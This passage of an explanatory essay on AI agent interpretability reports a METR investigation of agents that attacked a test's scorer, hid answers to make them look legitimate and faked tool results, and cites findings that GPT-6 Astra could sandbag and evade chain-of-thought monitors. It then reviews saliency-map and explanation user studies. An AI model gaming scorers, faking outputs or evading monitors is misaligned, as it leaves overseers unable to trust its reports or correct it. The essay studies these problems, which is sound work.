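| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's automatic scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
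| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task concerned | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, or more than three for each agent. When limited to one main motive per agent, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled about 60 per cent of the agents as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent as trying to find solutions or records. METR writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer, but also that it had no time to check the tags carefully, that the two main motives were often hard to separate, and that many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful. An agent might still have joined the attack without a tagged reason, since a tag shows only that the reason appears in the text.

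The agents' behaviour provides better evidence for one part of this account. Within hours, they had worked out answers that would have passed the automatic check. They wrote in their reasoning that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer that they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, but agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers, and the group spent days trying to make the answers look legitimate. These efforts make little sense unless the agents believed what they wrote about the scorer.

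The evidence that agents wanted to help one another is harder to interpret. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task and benefit only other agents, and described this in their reasoning as altruistic. But several also wrote that they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. Others gave in to pressure from agents coordinating the work. An agent trained to collaborate, or one that treated a request as an instruction, might have done the same.

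The natural way to tell these explanations apart is to restart an agent from the moment of its decision, remove the request or correct the belief about the scorer, and see what it does. METR couldn't do this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

METR's findings also depend on the AI agents that did most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious contribution an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. METR also couldn't rule out that the analysis was deliberately deceptive, since copies of the same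 model had taken part in the attack.

People misread the material too. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

These problems make it risky to rely on what a search didn't find. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. That fits the rest of the report, but an earlier search for deception had missed faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total.

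### Where the reasoning was better evidence than the log

The faked results are also the investigation's best argument for reading chains of thought. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". The log of actions is false at that point, but the agent wrote in its reasoning that the trick had worked. All the fakes METR found were small tests like this one. A search for agents trying to falsify their reasoning found none, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too.

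The reasoning also recorded options that the agents considered and rejected. One agent thought of emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first then wrote that it wouldn't send the email. A log of actions would not show that anyone had considered an email. The order of the messages makes it quite likely that the veto affected the decision, though this is only one case.

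OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitorability* means how well a reader of the reasoning can detect what the model is doing or planning. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. If an agent writes that it plans to cheat and then cheats, the text was a useful warning even if it left out much of what led to the decision.

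### Does the text name what changed the answer?

A chain of thought can misstate the cause of a decision by omitting a factor that changed it or crediting one that made no difference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests for both errors by changing one factor in a prompt and recording whether the model's decision changes. The factor's influence, $\mathcal I$, is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. Similarly, $M$ is 1 if the model's explanation mentions the factor and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation passes if $M = \mathcal I$.

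Suppose a language model controls robot 3, and robot 1 sends it the message "the pile is clear". If robot 3 steps forward with the message but waits without it, an explanation of the step that leaves out the message is incomplete. If robot 3 steps forward with or without the message, an explanation that credits the message is wrong.

The researchers also use this result as a reward, so that the model learns to mention only the factors that influence it. They test whether this behavior carries over to new data and to other kinds of change, such as inserting random text or adding a user's opinion. This test is essential because a model could earn the reward by learning which factors usually matter in the training prompts, which an outside observer could also learn without any insight into the model.

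The test can wrongly reject an explanation when either of two inputs is enough to produce the action. Measuring contributions by removing one robot at a time has the same problem. If robot 3 can also see the cleared pile, deleting the message doesn't change its action, so an explanation that mentions the message fails the test even if the network used it. The inspector should therefore also try removing the message and the view of the pile together.

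Passing the test would not show that the text caused the decision. The message could have changed the action through the network's activations and separately produced the sentence about it. An inspector can test this more directly with a chain of thought, because the text comes before the action. Suppose the inspector changes "the pile is clear" to "the pile is blocked" in robot 3's reasoning and leaves the original message in place. If the change makes robot 3 wait, the sentence itself affects the choice. If robot 3 steps forward anyway, something else probably determined the decision.

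### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Written reasoning can be better evidence for some models than for others. OpenAI found in earlier work that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told they were being monitored. Larger models had more control, but control declined as models reasoned for longer.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

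OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is plausible as long as the model still needs to write out its steps to solve hard problems, which leaves it less room to hide them.

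Some researchers worry that future models won't reason in steps that people can read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts it quotes feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read the steps at all. They didn't claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

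Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI presents as evidence of better alignment. If the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra writing less incriminating text there. OpenAI could check this by judging both models on the same tasks with a monitor that sees only their actions, provided that the record of those actions is genuine.

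## Testing whether an explanation is true and whether it helps

Any explanation of why robot 3 waits, whether it is a sentence, a decision tree or a heat map, implies that the robot would act differently if some particular thing changed. An inspector can test the explanation by changing that thing and seeing what the robot does. Researchers have examined this kind of test most closely for saliency maps, which are heat maps of an agent's input. Even a true explanation can still confuse the person who reads it, so inspectors need a separate test with people to find out whether it helps.

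### How to make a saliency map

Suppose robot 3 has a camera, and its network gives stepping forward a score of 4. A *gradient* map, also called a Jacobian map, shows how quickly that score changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The map is fast to compute but only shows the effect of tiny changes. For a *perturbation* map, a program blurs one small region of the image at a time and compares the network's outputs before and after. If blurring robot 1 lowers the score to 1.5 and blurring a wall lowers it to 3.9, robot 1 appears bright on the map and the wall appears dark.

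*Object masking* uses a program that finds whole objects by comparing the image with templates, paints over each one in the background colour and records how the action values change. *Attention* maps show how much weight a layer of the network gives each region of the image before passing it on, so the network must have such a layer. A high weight shows that information from a region reached the later layers, but not how they used it.

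Blurring or painting over objects can produce images that robot 3's camera never took in training, so the network's reaction to a smudge in the corridor may reveal little about how it reacts to an empty corridor. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls such changes *distortions* when they alter the pixels but not the state of the game.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the model for those interventions. The definition is for language models but also suits agents well. For example, a saliency map made by blurring fails the second condition unless the agent also trained on blurred images.

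### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods. Eleven of the papers used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, making 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with additional or more direct evidence.

One of the three claims concerned Seaquest, a submarine game. The researchers suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface when oxygen was low, so they ran it several more times and found that it died mostly of suffocation. The researchers behind the other two claims changed the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, they put an extra pellet beside a path that the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves, as one would expect if it had memorised the route. In Space Invaders, they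 inverted the formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

Some claims were too vague to test. One was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. The researchers could have made this testable by predicting that the agent would act the same way if an enemy replaced the diver.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form that names what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned from it, and what behaviour results. They tested three claims in this form on agents without memory, using versions of two Atari games in which they could change the game itself.

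### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

In Breakout, a player can open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps often light up at the tunnel, which people have taken as evidence that the agent aims there. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the wall and its tunnel sideways. If the brightness reflected a general idea of a tunnel, it should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the wall moved left and grew when the wall moved right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but the original pattern still didn't return. The brightness therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

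This undermines the inference from the map, but it doesn't settle whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the experiment measured brightness, not where the ball went. A more direct test would count how often the ball enters the tunnel at each position. A wall shifted by a few pixels is also unfamiliar to the agent, which may explain some of the change.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a game in which the player moves through a network of passages and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to follow a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000.

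The agent's reward changed in all four cases, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score in the saliency maps followed almost the same course as before. With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation, so it would have been hard to tell a good run from a bad one by looking only at the maps.

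Atrey and colleagues write that only one of these correlations was statistically significant, but their appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four. Those p-values are unreliable because they match a calculation that treats 1,000 successive time steps as independent observations, although each step closely resembles the last. Atrey and colleagues also set saliency to zero after an agent died, which could produce some correlation by itself.

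The map was still useful because it highlighted the score, and changing the score did affect the agent. But the map would look the same whether the agent used the score as a guide or the strange numbers just disrupted its network.

The third claim was that nearby enemies are brighter on the saliency map because the agent has learned to spot and avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames of Amidar, object saliency had little correlation with distance from the agent for most of the five enemies, although for one the correlation was −0.275. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer and farther away, the correlations were all between −0.06 and 0.04.

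In the appendix, perturbation maps made from the recordings were brighter at nearer enemies. This held for all five enemies, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that varied with distance, perhaps the enemy's place on the board, may have produced the pattern in the recordings. The main text reports no correlation for these maps, which understates how much the researchers learned by moving the enemies.

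Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps should be used to explore an agent's behavior, not to explain it. They tested only a few claims in two games, but the advice is sound. A bright region is a good place to try a change, and the agent's reaction to that change is better evidence of whether the region matters to the agent than its brightness is.

### Work on saliency since then

Perturbation maps depend on settings, such as how large an area to blur, so two inspectors can get different maps from the same network. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) offers a way to tune these settings and presents what it calls the first computational comparison of how faithful different saliency maps are for deep reinforcement learning agents.

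*Explain Your Move* (2019) tried to make the maps more specific by introducing SARFA, which highlights a region only if perturbing it affects the chosen action in particular. In studies with chess, people found these maps easier to interpret than older ones, but this result doesn't show whether the maps are faithful to the policy.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the lack of systematic, quantitative analysis of saliency and measures how an agent's attention changes during training. One of the earlier studies it reviews found that agents' attention in Atari games became more like human gaze as their play improved. Such measurements can show when a change happened, but an agent that looks where a person looks may still use what it sees differently.

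*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) objects to human gaze as a standard for this reason. It also criticises an influential early paper on Atari saliency for verifying its maps only in an experiment where the researchers had inserted the important feature themselves. It instead proposes a simulated Atari console that works with gradient methods. All of the console's operations are known, so researchers can check an explanation against what the console actually does. A method that gives wrong answers about the console deserves little trust elsewhere. Even if a method succeeds, researchers would still have to test it on learned networks, which may work quite differently from a designed machine.

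### A procedure for testing an explanation

Suppose a saliency map of robot 3's camera image lights up whenever robot 1 passes the corner, and an inspector concludes that robot 3 sets off because it sees robot 1 coming back from the pile. The inspector could test this conclusion as follows, based on the approach of Atrey and colleagues.

1. *State a claim that could fail.* "Robot 3 usually leaves within two steps of seeing robot 1 come from the pile, and usually stays if robot 1 is going towards it." Adding numbers before the test makes it harder to explain away a bad result.
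2. *Choose a change that isolates the supposed cause.* The inspector makes robot 1 pass the corner in the opposite direction, through the same cells and at the same step. Removing robot 1 altogether would be a worse test because it would also leave a cell free. Atrey and colleagues use the term *fat-hand* for an intervention that accidentally changes something else that matters.
3. *Predict the result, including what a rival explanation implies.* If robot 3 just follows anything that moves, it should leave in both versions.
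4. *Run enough episodes.* Each pair should start from the same situation and differ only in robot 1's direction. If neither the policies nor the simulator involve chance, repeating an episode adds nothing, so the inspector has to vary the layout or the starting positions.
5. *Compare the results with the predictions, and add a control.* The control is a change of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as turning robot 1 around in a distant room. If robot 3 reacts to that as well, the simulator or the inspector's method may be disturbing it.

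The number of episodes depends on the size of the effect. If robot 3 leaves with probability $p_1$ in one version and $p_2$ in the other, and each version has $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

If the rates are 90 and 10 per cent, running 20 episodes of each version gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, far smaller than the 80-point difference. If the rates are 60 and 50 per cent, the standard error with 20 episodes is about 16 points, larger than the difference itself. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 400 episodes of each version.

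These episodes all come from one trained team. A claim about what a training method tends to produce needs evidence from several teams, each trained from a different random seed.

### When the other robots react

In a team, changing what one robot does also changes what the others observe. Suppose the inspector keeps robot 1 at the pile to see whether robot 3 still sets off. Robot 1 now blocks robot 2's way out, so robot 2 goes round by the corner and meets robot 3, which then sets off. The inspector might conclude that meeting robot 1 doesn't matter, but robot 3 may have set off because it met robot 2.

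The cleanest comparison uses the first step at which robot 3's observation differs between the two versions. Its earlier observations are the same in both, so any difference in its action probabilities comes from that observation. To follow robot 3 for longer, the inspector can replay the other robots' recorded actions while only robot 3 reacts. This works for a few steps, until a recorded move becomes impossible because another robot is in the way. Letting all three policies react shows a developer how changing robot 1 would affect the team, but it doesn't explain robot 3's choice. The inspector should report which test they used.

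Atrey and colleagues warn that their method wouldn't work well for repeated interventions on recurrent agents, because these agents can memorise. One change alters robot 3's memory, so a second change in the same episode tests the combined effect of both. The inspector should make one change per episode and restart from a saved copy that includes every robot's memory.

Suddenly moving robot 1 can also give robot 3 a history that can't occur in normal operation. If robot 1 jumps to the corner at step nine, robot 3 may still remember seeing it elsewhere at step eight. Sending robot 1 by another route from step four gives robot 3 a consistent history.

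### What people like and what they can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that many user studies only ask people for their opinions. They recommend scoring what people can do with an explanation, such as predicting the agent's next action or goal, or finding a change that would make it act differently. When people work alongside agents, they suggest measuring the team's results and how often its members get in each other's way. These measures also have weaknesses, because the next action may be easy to guess and a team may succeed without using the explanation.

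A study by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, measured only preference. A *contrastive* explanation answers the question "Why this rather than that?" In their method, the user proposes another course of action, and the program adds a bonus $Q_I$ for the proposed actions to the agent's learned values $Q_t$:

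$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a).$$

It simulates the policy derived from $Q_f$ alongside the original policy and lists the consequences that differ, such as ending up in a trap.

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for an agent in a small grid with traps and a monster. The participants chose the explanation in each pair that most helped them understand the agent, and said which properties had guided their choice. They preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers point out that the best next action was usually obvious, so an explanation of that action alone may have seemed trivial. The participants didn't have to use the explanations for anything, so we can't tell from this study whether the ones they preferred were more helpful.

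Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict an agent's moves in a maze from a decision tree. A *complete* tree always gave the move. A *contrastive* tree gave it only where the agent's move differed from that of Alice, a player whose simple rule the participants had memorised, and otherwise indicated that the agent did the same as Alice. The trees were either small, with four or five end points, or large, with nine or ten.

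People were significantly faster with complete trees when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. When both were small, complete trees seemed easier, but the difference in speed was not quite significant. Contrastive trees had no clear advantage even when they were smaller. Accuracy ranged from 72 to 92 per cent, with no significant differences.

These results are a good reason not to assume that an explanation helps just because people explain things to each other that way. But Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited for failing the practice questions, so the remaining 51 were probably better than average at reading trees. Alice's rule was also new to them, whereas a rescue worker who asks why robot 3 didn't follow the usual procedure already knows that procedure well and might benefit more from a contrast.

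### Better descriptions without better predictions

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who understand an agent better can also predict it better. The 124 participants, who had no background in AI, watched an agent in a simple strategy game choose which of four objects to attack at 14 decision points. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward decomposition drawn as bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each choice before seeing any explanation of it. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

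The group with both displays gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. The two displays also seemed to help people notice different things. The agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy, a fault left over from random exploration in training. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

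However, none of the groups got better at predicting the agent's actions over the session, and the best display varied from one decision to the next. At three decisions, the people with both displays did worst and those with neither did best. At one of these, a simple guess that the agent would attack the weakest enemy was correct, but some people with more information tried to use all of it and got the answer wrong. At every decision, having both displays added more time than the sum of what each added alone.

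The scores for descriptions may partly reflect what the displays showed people. Someone who has looked at reward bars for two hours is likely to mention that the agent maximises its reward, and that statement earned points. The person has learned something real about the agent, but not enough to predict its next move.

Adding saliency maps to clips of important moments has also done little to improve people's understanding. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports this result from Huber and colleagues, who added the maps to HIGHLIGHTS summaries. In the paper's own study, reward decomposition helped substantially. The paper suggests that it helped because it shows what the agent prefers, which a saliency map can't. But the two studies also differed in other ways, so they aren't a direct comparison.

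### Confident and wrong

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four types of explanation on the same task in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. A hundred people saw explanations of single moments and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

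| What people saw | Correct goals | Average confidence, 1 to 5 | Rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent acting in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| A sentence about the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| A SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often when using the sentence. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. The expected rewards got the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy, so anyone choosing an explanation by its ratings would have preferred the sentence to the rewards.

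Most of the success with expected rewards came from one goal, losing a life. Only the agent with that goal had negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. The saliency maps were at a disadvantage because they concern a single action, and the same action can serve several goals. The video may have done well simply because it showed more behaviour, which can reveal a goal without showing how the network chooses actions. A group that saw only the game screen would have shown how much each explanation added.

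Towers and colleagues' results are a warning about studies that report only ratings, like the one of MARLens.

Studies should also test separately how an explanation affects trust. A good explanation should raise trust in a reliable agent and lower it in an unreliable one, so a study needs to include both kinds of agent. In research on other kinds of models, Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations could manipulate people's trust.

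### Can anyone repair the agent?

Developers often want explanations because an agent is failing. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of fault finding. In one, by Olson and colleagues, non-experts examined a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. After they saw altered game states that would have changed the agent's action, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent.

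Another study let people search an agent's behaviour with their own queries. At first, participants who watched fixed HIGHLIGHTS clips had more correct ideas about the agent, so a test of first guesses alone would have favoured the clips. Participants with the interactive tool did better only after they had used it to check their ideas.

Rachum and colleagues want to score explanations by repairs. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, a language model that writes code receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly. The planned faults include a sensor that reads 5°C too high and traffic signals trained at quiet times but used at rush hour. The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair recovers, kept between 0 and 1:

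$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}.$$

Suppose a fault lowers the rescue team's average reward from 18 to 6. With an explanation method, the language model repairs the team and raises the reward to 15, a score of 0.75. Without one, it raises the reward to 12, a score of 0.5. The method is credited with the difference, 0.25.

The design's best feature is that it subtracts the result the programmer gets without an explanation, because a capable programmer may find the fault just by reading the code. Rachum and colleagues also predict that some methods will do harm in some cases, by reporting a true symptom that isn't the cause, which would mislead the programmer. The benchmark has no results yet. Its results will apply directly to language models that repair agents, but people may need different explanations. A repair can also succeed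 without anyone understanding the fault, so a high score won't establish that an explanation is faithful.

For a team, a benchmark of this kind should include faults that appear only when the agents act together. For example, robot 1 could lift one step too early whenever robot 2 arrives from the east. Each robot might look normal when examined separately, so this fault would test whether a method can reveal coordination problems.

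### A checklist for a published explanation

The first seven questions concern truth and the last four usefulness. An explanation can do well on either group and fail the other.

| Question to ask | What to suspect if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does it concern the network that chose the action, with the inputs that network really had? | It may describe a critic, or information that the agent never received |
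| Would some possible result prove it wrong? | It is an idea for an experiment |
| Did the researchers change the supposed cause and measure the agent's behaviour? | The cause may only accompany the behaviour |
| Did the change leave other relevant things alone and produce a situation like those in training? | The agent may have reacted to a side effect or to something unfamiliar |
| In a team, is it clear which other agents could react, and what happened to each agent's memory? | One agent may get the credit or blame for another's response |
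| Did the test include a rival explanation and a control? | The rival may predict the same result |
| Did it cover enough episodes, and several trained teams if the claim is general? | The finding may hold only for a few recordings or a single team |
| Did people have to predict, choose or repair something, with answers scored against what the agent really did? | They may have liked the explanation without understanding the agent |
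| Did a comparison group do the same task with no explanation, or with a simple one such as a replay? | The task may have been easy anyway |
| Did the study check whether confident people were right more often, and whether people trusted good agents more than bad ones? | The explanation may persuade people without informing them |
| Do the participants and the task resemble the people and decisions that the explanation is for? | It may help students with a small maze but not an operator with a large team |
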